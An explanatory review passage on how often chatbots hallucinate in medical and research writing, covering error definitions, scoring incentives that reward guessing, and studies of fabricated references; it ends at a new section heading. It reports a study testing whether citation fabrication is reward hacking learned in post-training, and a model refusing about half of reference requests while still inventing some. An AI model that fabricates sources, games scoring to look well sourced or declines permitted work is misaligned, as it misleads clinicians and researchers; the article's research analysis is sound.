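# Chatbot hallucination in clinical and research writing: the evidence and how it is tested

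## What counts as a hallucination and how a test for one is built

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that people use through conversation. Doctors, patients and researchers ask these programs clinical questions and use them to summarise patient records or draft scientific papers. Their output is nearly always fluent, but some of it is wrong. A summary may include a symptom the patient never had, or a draft may cite a journal article that doesn't exist. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning fluent output that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by its source. Published rates of hallucination in medicine vary widely, partly because models differ and partly because researchers define the error differently and count it in different units.

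### How a model writes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Further training, called post-training, makes the model more likely to produce answers that people rate as helpful and correct. The model doesn't look anything up unless it is connected to a search tool.

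The reference at the end of a medical paragraph follows a pattern that recurs throughout the training text: surnames with initials, a year, a title in the usual vocabulary, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Models reproduce this pattern very well, but they can't use it to work out which page numbers belong to which article. They still produce likely-looking digits, so a wrong reference looks as polished as a right one.

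Chatbots can also make up dates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025 it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

### Six kinds of error

Suppose a model receives the abstract of a drug trial and writes a paragraph about it. In this invented trial, 412 adults with high blood pressure took a new drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The drug lowered systolic pressure (the upper figure of a reading) by 6 mm Hg more than the placebo, and 9% of patients on the drug stopped taking it because of dizziness. The model's paragraph could go wrong in at least six ways.

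| Error | What a checker asks | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| False against the world | Does established knowledge contradict it? | "Doctors diagnose hypertension from a systolic pressure of 110." |
| Unsupported by the source | Does the abstract contain it? | "The patients had a mean age of 61." |
| Fabricated reference | Does the cited work exist? | A citation to a five-year follow-up that nobody ran |
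| Metadata error | Do author, year, journal and identifier match the real work? | The right trial with the wrong year |
| Omission | Is something important missing? | No mention of the dizziness |
| Overstatement | Is the claim stronger than the evidence? | "The drug brings high blood pressure under control." |

A statement, such as that the mean age is 61, can be true and still lack support in the source. Whether it then counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which support is the only criterion. It defines a "fact" as whatever the training documents could contain, with no separate test of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. Computer scientists also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict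 the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world.

Medical authors have tended to define the word more broadly. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content a model generates. Their five clusters cover factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, incomplete reasoning and fabricated sources. A wrong diagnosis is a hallucination under this definition, so the "hallucination rate" comes close to an ordinary error rate. The rate also depends on how strictly each output is judged. In one example that Kim and colleagues take from earlier work, a clinical note records that a patient denied edema (swelling from fluid), and a model's summary says she denied leg swelling. They class the leg swelling as hallucinated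 because edema can affect any part of the body. A reader could fairly object that a patient who denies all such swelling has denied it in her legs.

Even references need a rule for what counts as fabricated, although a cited work either exists or does not. A citation with the wrong year and page usually still leads to the intended article, and that is a metadata error. If the wrong details identify a different real article, Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counts the citation as fabricated, but concedes that this part of the classification is the easiest to criticize as arbitrary. A researcher who reserves "fabricated" for works that do not exist would count fewer fabrications in the same list.

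Omission differs from the other errors because it adds no false sentence to the output. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy can pass every check for hallucination and still endanger the patient more than a wrong page number would. For overstatement, graders must judge how far a claim has been exaggerated, and even careful graders will disagree.

### The dispute over the word

Robin Emsley, who edits the journal *Schizophrenia*, objected early to the term "hallucination". In the summer of 2023, while planning a study of brain changes under antipsychotic drugs, he asked ChatGPT which brain regions to examine. It suggested the thalamus and, when asked, gave five supporting references. Emsley (2023) reports in *ChatGPT* that the first was a real study with a different focus. He could not trace three of the other four, whose digital identifiers led to unrelated publications. When he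 asked the chatbot to correct one reference, it apologised and gave another false one, and then a third.

Emsley argued that hallucinations are false perceptions and that a chatbot perceives nothing, so he called the errors he had encountered "fabrications and falsifications". He took both words from the US Office of Research Integrity, which defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating, changing or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research. These are definitions of misconduct, and they fit poorly with a program that has no evident intent to deceive. Emsley recognized this and offered "confabulations" for anyone who assumes no malice.

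Emsley's two terms separate invented references from misreported real papers, a distinction that "hallucination" blurs. ChatGPT made both kinds of error, and some of the papers it misreported were Emsley's own. He noted that false references had drawn most of the attention because they are the easiest errors to detect. A study that only checks whether references exist will miss every misreported paper.

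"Confabulation" has since taken on a narrower technical meaning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, uses it for arbitrary answers that change when someone repeats the same question, as the three birthdays did. A model that gives the same wrong dose every time would not be confabulating in that sense. "Hallucination" is still the general term, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines it as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

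### Why guessing pays

Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, gave the best-known statistical explanation of hallucination, first in the 2025 preprint and then in *Nature*. One part covers pretraining and the other covers scoring.

The first part compares writing with sorting. Mix valid statements with an equal number of random plausible errors, and use the language model as a sorter: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that

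error rate ≥ 2 × (missorting rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible errors. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small because each person has 364 wrong dates. If nothing in the data separates a true birthday from a false one, the sorter often fails, so the model must produce false output even when the training text contains no errors. A related theorem links the error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

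This theorem explains invented references less well than one might expect. Published works tend to turn up many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, so few of them should be facts that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't come from the theorem.

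All of this concerns a model that has only been pretrained. In a recorded talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that later training could in principle eliminate hallucination, because a model can always reply "I don't know". The second part of the account is about why that has not happened.

Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Most tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention, that is, a refusal to answer for want of reliable grounds. Answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a guess pays even at odds of 1 in 365. Now charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes

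p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5 an error costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3 (the preprint misprints this as 2), and at 0.9 it costs 9. Under the 3-point penalty, a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure gains 0.2.

The scoring method can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero, higher than both. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential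 benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining.

They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. In February 2026 they tested a simple safeguard on four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy in all four models, so a developer trying to rank well on a leaderboard would have reason to leave it out. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score.

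That experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a safeguard. It did not involve training models under different rules and comparing them, so the claim that leaderboards affect how released chatbots behave still rests on a reasonable argument about developers' incentives. Kalai and colleagues also grant that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. For example, a doctor who asks about a dose will not say how sure the chatbot should be before it replies.

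### The parts of a test

A hallucination rate can change with any part of the test's set-up, including the task, such as answering a clinical question, summarising a record or listing references, and the items chosen for it. Naboulsi divided 900 questions into those about well-indexed works, those about real but little-cited works, and those with no correct citation at all. The last group took the most labour because Naboulsi had to establish that a work did not exist, and searched four databases for near matches before accepting each item.

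Many study reports give too little weight to the prompt, the text the user types. Naboulsi kept each model fixed and changed only the instruction. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models, and asking for a longer answer did not explain the increase. Two studies of "ChatGPT and references" may therefore disagree because one asked for sources and the other checked whether the model gave any without being asked.

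Results also depend on the exact model. "ChatGPT" is a product name that has covered many models, and providers update their systems without changing the label. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in orthodontics*, lists the version, the date of testing, the prompt, the earlier conversation and the provider's updates among the things that affect a result, and finds that studies report versions and dates inconsistently. Settings also matter, such as whether the model works through intermediate reasoning before it answers. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited evaluations of language models in medicine, law, education and other applied fields. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing, and only 21.2% of articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning was on.

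In a closed-book test, the model answers from its training alone. A search-connected model looks up documents before or while it answers, which usually reduces hallucination. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing. Results from the two conditions should not be averaged together.

The researcher also needs a source of truth, such as a bibliographic database, the patient's record, a clinical guideline or a specialist's opinion. A grader, either a person or another language model, compares the output with that source. If the grader fails to find a real but obscure article, the grader will count a correct reference as fabricated, and the measured rate will be too high.

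### One answer, six rates

Another invented example illustrates the unit of counting. A chatbot answers a clinical question in ten sentences. Five of them have one reference each, and one of the other five gives a wrong dose. Two of the references have no faults, one has the wrong year, one leads to a real article that does not support the sentence, and one does not lead to any article.

| What the researcher counts | Count | "Hallucination rate" |
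|---|---|---|
| Sentences that are false | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| References that do not exist | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Existing references that fail to support their sentence | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Sentences that are false or whose citation gives no support | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| References with any defect | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Answers with at least one error | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The share of answers that contain a falsehood rises with answer length. If each sentence independently has a 1% chance of being false, about 10% of ten-sentence answers will contain a falsehood, as will about 39% of fifty-sentence answers, even though the error rate per sentence is the same.

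The error rate also depends on whether the denominator includes questions the chatbot declined to answer. GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% of all SimpleQA questions incorrectly, which is the rate that matters to someone deciding whether to install the program. About 57% of the answers it gave were wrong, and that rate matters to someone who already has an answer from it.

### Experts as graders, experts as a baseline

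Many medical studies rely on experts to score the output. A 2024 scoping review, *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, found 142 studies, most of them testing GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Medical professionals judged the answers in 56.3% of the studies, and researchers used examination questions in 37.3%.

Having experts grade a chatbot's answers is different from having them take the same test. In *Performance of large language models in mitral valve surgery patient education*, from June 2026, two surgeons independently scored chatbot answers to seven questions. Their scores show how good the two surgeons thought the answers were, but not whether surgeons would have written better ones. Finding that out requires an expert baseline, in which qualified people answer the same questions under the same conditions and graders score both sets, preferably without knowing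 who or what wrote each answer. A result such as "Doctors rated 80% of the answers acceptable" describes only how doctors graded the answers, though headlines tend to present it as a comparison with doctors.

Graders also disagree, and the usual measure of their agreement on categories is kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

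Suppose two graders each mark 10 of 100 sentences as false, and 5 of those are the same sentences. They agree on those 5 and on 85 sound ones, so raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each flagged a tenth of the sentences at random would agree 82% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. When errors are rare, raw agreement overstates how well the graders agree. For numerical scores, researchers often report an intraclass correlation, as the heart-surgery study did with 0.85. A study with a single grader, such as Naboulsi's, can report neither. Even when agreement is high, both graders may have made the same mistakes.

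### The models tested and the models in use

In December 2026 the strongest models open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Most published medical studies are about much older models. For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026. Wherever a title or abstract named a model, they measured the time from that model's release to the study's publication, using the newest if there were several. The average rose from about four months to about eighteen. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old.

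Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the time needed for approval, recruitment, follow-up and peer review explains less than expected about why randomised trials test outdated models. Among studies of model families still receiving updates, randomised trials lagged no further behind than other designs. The difference lay in which models researchers chose to test, with 62% of the trials evaluating a family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Only 22 trials named a current family, so the analysis may have missed some effect of slow timelines. Half of the randomised trials that named a model did not identify the version precisely enough for anyone to know which system the patients or doctors had used.

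A model's age is only one reason a test can trail the best available system. Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish age from tier lag, in which researchers test a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is already on sale, and from missing information about settings. They also estimate that about half of the abstracts frame their conclusions around "AI" in general, so readers may apply a result from one old, cheap model to all models.

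A study's results are not wrong just because it tested an older model. Gringras and Salahshoor make this point themselves, and they did not rerun any study on a newer model. A newer release also may not have fixed a given fault. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, a multicentre study from October 2026, found higher average scores in later releases but wide variation among models of the same period. It advises hospitals to freeze the version they use and to test again before any upgrade.

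## Asking a model for references and looking each one up

In the usual test, a researcher asks a closed-book model for references, then searches for each one to see whether the work exists and whether the citation describes it correctly. A librarian can usually settle whether a cited article exists without knowing any medicine. Checking whether the work supports the sentence that cites it is a separate task.

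### The first reports, 2023 and 2024

Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), in *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*, reported two requests they made to the chatbot a few months after its release. In the first, they asked how homocystinuria, an inherited disorder of amino-acid metabolism, leads to osteoporosis, and then asked for references. ChatGPT listed five papers from the early 2000s, each with a PMID, the number that identifies an article in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. None of the five titles existed, and all five PMIDs belonged to unrelated papers. In the second, they asked for a short essay on liver involvement in late-onset Pompe disease, an inherited disorder of glycogen storage. ChatGPT wrote a confident essay even though almost nothing had been published about liver problems in the late-onset form. Doctors know of these problems from the severe infantile form.

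A case like this proves that a model can invent references in response to ordinary questions, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens. Suppose a model invents 55% of its references, each independently of the others. It will produce five false ones in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.55 to the fifth power is 0.05. Five out of five is therefore hard to reconcile with a rate far below one half, but it can't distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 100%. Even that conclusion assumes too much, because references in a single reply are unlikely to be independent, and a physician who received five sound references had no reason to write to a journal about it. Emsley's exchange about antipsychotic drugs, from the same year, has the same limits.

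Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, had GPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers and looked up all 115 references. They found that 47% were fabricated, 46% were real papers cited with errors, and 7% were real and accurately cited. Gravel and colleagues, also in 2023, checked 59 references that ChatGPT attached to its answers to medical questions and classed 41 (69%) as fabricated.

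In *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines. The reviews contained 636 citations in all. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Among the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error. Therefore, about 26% of GPT-3.5's citations (0.45 × 0.57) and about 62% of GPT-4's (0.82 × 0.76) were real and free of substantive errors.

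In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard to find the studies that belonged in each of 11 published systematic reviews. A systematic review collects all the research on a question that meets stated criteria. They reported hallucination rates of 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Bard. Only 16 of GPT-4's 119 references matched a study that the human reviewers had included, and none of Bard's 104 did.

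Chelli and colleagues called a reference hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. Under that rule, a citation with the right title but the wrong author and year is a hallucination, while Walters and Wilder would have looked for the work itself and recorded a real citation with errors. Because GPT-4's rates of 28.6% and 18% come from different tasks and different rules, the difference between them does not show whether the model got worse.

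In *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Aljamaan and colleagues (2024) tried to combine all such faults into one score. It adds up faults in six bibliographic items and in the reference's relevance to the prompt, so a higher score is worse. They gave six chatbots the same ten medical prompts and requested ten references for each. ChatGPT-3.5 and Microsoft's Bing scored 11, Perplexity 7, and the literature-search tools Elicit and SciSpace 1. Bard supplied no references. The most common fault was irrelevance, in 308 of 500 references, while 169 had a faulty title. Real but irrelevant articles and nonexistent ones both raise the score, so the total doesn't separate these two problems, which call for different remedies. The ranking also mixes references recalled from training with references found by search, so it is little help in judging what the models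 had retained from training.

### Filling a gap in a published paragraph

None of these early counts covers a model that a hospital or university would choose today. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields, from cardiology to public health, and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. The model had to fill the gap with a complete reference, including title, authors, journal, year and either a PMID or a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code that links to an article online). The researchers accepted any real paper, even if it wasn't the one they had removed.

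In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a fake that Topaz and colleagues had found in an audit of printed papers. The other 19 had lost a genuine reference. This let the team test whether the same text would produce the same fake again, and it rarely did. The models' titles had little in common with the printed fakes, with an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers overlapped in 0.1% of cases. The models were apparently inventing new references rather than repeating fakes that already circulate.

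The drawback of this choice is that a sentence that once cited a fake reference may make a claim that no good reference supports. Such sentences make up nearly three-quarters of the test. Topaz and colleagues reweighted each model's results to the planned mix of 50 and 19 passages and found little change. That check corrects for uneven sampling but doesn't show how much lower the rate might be on ordinary, well-sourced paragraphs.

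The team ran the models without web search in April and July 2026 through APIs, the interfaces that companies use to build models into their own software. They used two wordings of the prompt and repeated the runs. Where the provider allowed it, they also tried two settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely next one. After discarding 359 empty or broken replies, they had 24,518 responses.

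A program then looked for each title in four indexes: PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It ignored case and punctuation and computed a similarity with a standard Python function,

similarity = 2M / T,

where M is the number of characters in the stretches that match and T is the number of characters in both titles together. A score of 0.90 or more made the indexed paper a candidate. For two titles of 100 characters each, 90 characters have to match, so the rule forgives a small slip in the wording. It would also let through two different trials whose titles differ only in "men" and "women", and for that reason a person reviewed every candidate. No language model took part in the sorting.

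| Class | Rule | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title matches a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to that paper | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches no paper in the search | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refuses to supply a reference | 1.7% |

The 95% confidence interval for the fabricated share is 50.2% to 60.5%. That is wide for 24,518 responses because Topaz and colleagues calculated it by resampling the 69 paragraphs. Responses to the same paragraph tend to go wrong together, so the test provides only 69 independent pieces of evidence about how hard medical paragraphs are in general.

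The 55.4% figure is close to Walters and Wilder's 55% for GPT-3.5 only by coincidence, so the match doesn't show that nothing changed in three years. The later figure pools leading commercial systems with very small ones, and a different choice of 26 models would have changed it. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated references 98.4% of the time and never produced a verifiable one. At the other end, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references in 10.2% of responses. For the five models first released in 2026, the pooled figure was 35.3%, with an interval from 29.2% to 41.8%.

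A real paper would count as fabricated here if its title was badly garbled or no index listed it. Such cases are probably few, because Google Scholar covers a great deal and OpenAlex turned up 548 real works from outside biomedicine, which suggests that the search was broad.

### Real papers, invented coauthors

Topaz and colleagues compared the journal, year and author list in each verifiable reference with the paper's own record. The journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Faulty lists typically began with the real first author and continued with coauthors who had nothing to do with the paper. A plausible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that first authors are named throughout scientific prose, in phrases like "Smith et al.", while fourth and fifth authors appear only in full reference lists.

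Altogether 48.3% of the verifiable references were right in every field. Since 30.9% of all responses were verifiable, the share of all responses that a writer could have pasted into a manuscript unchanged was

30.9% × 48.3% = 14.9%.

Among the five models from 2026 it was 31.8%. No model exceeded 54.6%, and 11 of the 26 stayed below 10%.

The marking rule for authors required the names to follow the true order from the beginning, each with the right surname and first initial, so one invented coauthor made the list wrong. But a model that gave the first author and then "et al." received full credit. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore score differently if one usually listed more names.

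| Model | Verifiable, share of all responses | Author list right, share of verifiable references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19.9%. The difference between the two Claude models is almost entirely in the coauthors they listed, so someone who checked only whether the references existed would have rated those two models equal.

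These errors are less harmful than inventions. A reader who has the right title and a working identifier will reach the paper and can copy the correct names from it. If nobody corrects the names, the coauthors lose credit. Partial matches are more awkward because the identifier leads to a different paper. One model gave the exact title of a published study of fat tissue in cardiovascular disease with the PMID of an orthodontics paper, and another gave a correct immunotherapy title with the identifier of an economics paper. A reader who follows such a link may decide that the whole reference is fake, even though a search for the title would find the real paper.

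GPT-4 in Walters and Wilder's test in 2023 did better, at about 62% sound citations, than the best model in 2026 did here. It would be wrong to see decline in that. A model writing a literature review picks the works it cites and can stay with famous ones. A model facing a gap in somebody else's paragraph has to find a paper on whatever that sentence happens to be about, and Topaz and colleagues also asked for an identifier, the part of a reference that models recall worst. (Bhattacharyya and colleagues had already found the PMID to be the commonest error.)

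### When the model declines

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, and it also refused 52.1% of the requests, explaining that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. It answered the other 47.9%. Its rate among those answers is

10.2 / 47.9 = 21.3%.

About one in ten requests produced an invented reference, and about one in five of the references a user would have received were invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, and every other model declined less than 3% of the time.

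Whether Opus 4.8 handled the task better than a model that always answers depends on how much harm a fake reference does. Out of 100 requests, Opus 4.8 gave about 10 fabricated references and at most 38 real ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never refused, gave 13 fabricated references and about 77 verifiable ones. Switching from Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 4.5 therefore adds roughly 39 real papers and about 3 fakes. On these figures, Opus 4.8's caution is better only for someone who thinks that one fake does more harm than about 14 real papers do good. That corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 93% in the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues.

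A surgeon preparing a guideline might well set the threshold there, but a student who plans to check every reference would not. The comparison is rough, because Topaz and colleagues sampled the models unevenly and because it treats Sonnet 4.5's many wrong coauthor lists as harmless. Still, a model that refused only when it was about to invent something would lose no real papers. Opus 4.8 fell short of that, refusing many requests while still answering too many that it should have refused.

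### What raises or lowers the rate

In the 26-model test, the smallest model from each developer with models of different sizes gave the fewest verifiable references. The rate was 13.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, it rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 12.9% at 235 billion. This fits the idea that models produce closed-book references from memory and that larger models hold more in memory. The comparison doesn't isolate size, since models from the same developer can also differ in training, and newer ones have seen more recent papers.

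Whether a company had published its model's weights mattered less. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, fabricated references 33.6% of the time, less often than 10 of the 15 proprietary models. OpenAI's two downloadable gpt-oss models did so 78.6% and 89.2% of the time.

The user's instruction can matter as much as the choice of model. In the experiment on requests for citations, Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model, then put the 900 questions to twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. The checkpoints came from three families of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and each family had one base model, which had only been pretrained, and three post-trained versions. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. The first added nothing to the question, the second asked for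 at least two academic citations, the third stated that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and the fourth asked for a long answer but did not mention sources.

The measure was the share of answers with at least one citation that was fabricated or pointed to a real work that did not support the claim.

| Checkpoints | Plain question | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
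| Base | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.5 points |

Asking for sources more than doubled the share of bad answers from post-trained models, which are the kind people use. The difference between the two kinds of checkpoint was about as large on medical questions as on legal and academic ones.

The figures for base models are low because these models mostly didn't give citations when asked, not because they cited carefully. One base model, OLMo-2, gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, against 76% for the post-trained version. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model that Naboulsi added later, did fabricate more when asked for citations. The increase after post-training is the firmer result.

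Some of that increase probably occurs because asking for two citations gives an answer more chances to contain a bad one. Across all twelve checkpoints, the answers that cited anything had about 1.3 citations each after the plain question and about 2.2 after the request for sources. If every citation had a 50% chance of being false, going from one citation to two would raise the share of affected answers from 50% to 75% with no change in the quality of the citations. The prompt for a long answer doesn't remove this problem, because it produced fewer citations per answer than the request for sources did. Whether the citations are worse or just more numerous may not matter much to a user, who gets a bad reference either way, but it matters a good deal for explaining why models invent references.

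The explanation being tested was reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. People and programs that rate answers during post-training may prefer answers that look well sourced, and few will check the sources. Naboulsi reasoned that if this teaches models to fabricate, then over the stages of post-training, fabrication should rise fastest on questions about real but little-cited works, where a model is unlikely to recall the right answer and so more likely to invent one.

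This prediction failed, because fabrication rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works as on the obscure questions, where it went from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. The ratio between the two slopes, on the odds scale, was 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.21, which is consistent with no difference. The failure isn't decisive, because the design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the effect still did not appear.

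Naboulsi concedes that a simpler account could explain the same results. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, so a model asked for two citations will write two, whether or not it remembers any, even if it was never rewarded for looking scholarly. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changed with it. The experiment also included none of the large commercial models, so the size of the effect in ChatGPT or Claude is unknown.

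Telling the model that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, as in the third prompt, may be a partial remedy. With that instruction, 31.9% of answers contained a citation, compared with 67.7% for the plain question. A user who includes it should expect fewer references, including fewer good ones.

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in more familiar products. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references automatically against Crossref, OpenAlex and a preprint server. The systems produced more invalid or inconsistent references when the citation requirements were stricter. Because the documents were spread over four systems and several kinds of prompt, each comparison rests on only a few of them, and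 the result is best taken as agreeing with Naboulsi's much larger experiment. Davis and Mahmoud also noticed that relaxing the requirements involved a trade-off, since without them the systems more often produced unsupported ideas in the text itself.

Automatic lookups deserve some suspicion. In Naboulsi's experiment, the database search alone agreed with blind hand-checking on only 46% of a sample, so a language model with web access re-examined the doubtful cases. Agreement would probably be higher if the questions covered only medical articles, which are easier to trace than the court opinions that made up a third of the experiment's questions.

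### Whether the newest models still do it

In 2026, Topaz and colleagues reported an invented reference in more than a third of responses from that year's models. Less than three months later, on 28 November, "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past" was the first item in the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of links about scientific publishing.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, including Walters and Wilder's, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Given the original prompts for literature reviews, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, although some other models still did. In a commentary published the next day, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interpreted the results as showing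 that the leading models' fabrication rates were at or near zero, and added that any rate above zero was too high.

Queen and Zou class the fabrication of citations as an "expired" finding, which means that a fifth or less of the original effect remains in September 2026, based on a trend fitted across models by release date. If the effect is the rate of fabrication, a fifth of the original 55% is 11%, so the finding could count as expired with one citation in nine still invented. The label can also apply while individual models still invent many references. The low rates for the two named models are therefore stronger evidence than the label.

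These results and the 26-model test conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. A model asked for a short literature review can choose what to cite, and the safest choice is a famous work that appears thousands of times in the training text. It doesn't have that choice when it has to fill a gap in a specialised paragraph. Other results from Queen and Zou fit this explanation, since hallucinations in niche subjects and invented software package names have "weakened" since the original studies but still occur.

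The models differ as well. The newest system that Topaz and colleagues tested came out in May 2026, and the best models they tested already had rates far below the pooled 35.3%. GPT-5.5 gave verifiable references in 75.8% of responses, so it fabricated in at most 24.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 fabricated in at most 22.4%. Both rates must also be at least 13.0%, which was Sonnet 4.5's rate and the lowest of any model that rarely declined. Several months of progress could have lowered such rates a lot, and so could search. If the newer models could look works up, their low rates measure something other than memory.

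The evidence suggests that the leading models of late 2026 seldom invent works when they write a general review, but that a doctor who asks for a source for one narrow clinical statement, with search off, should still expect some invented references. The rate for the newest models is unknown. Smaller and cheaper models, which a hospital is most likely to run on its own computers, remain unsafe for this purpose. A model that rarely invents papers may also still list the wrong coauthors. This was the larger problem for Sonnet 4.5, which named a real paper three times out of four.

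Running the 69 passages through GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would answer much of this, but outside researchers don't have them. Topaz and colleagues are keeping the passages private because anyone who had them could identify the published papers that contain fake references.

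## Chatbots that search the web: does the cited source support the claim?

A chatbot that searches the web can copy a reference from a page it has just found instead of recalling one. This removes the main cause of invented papers, but the page may not contain what the chatbot attributes to it.

### How a chatbot writes an answer with links

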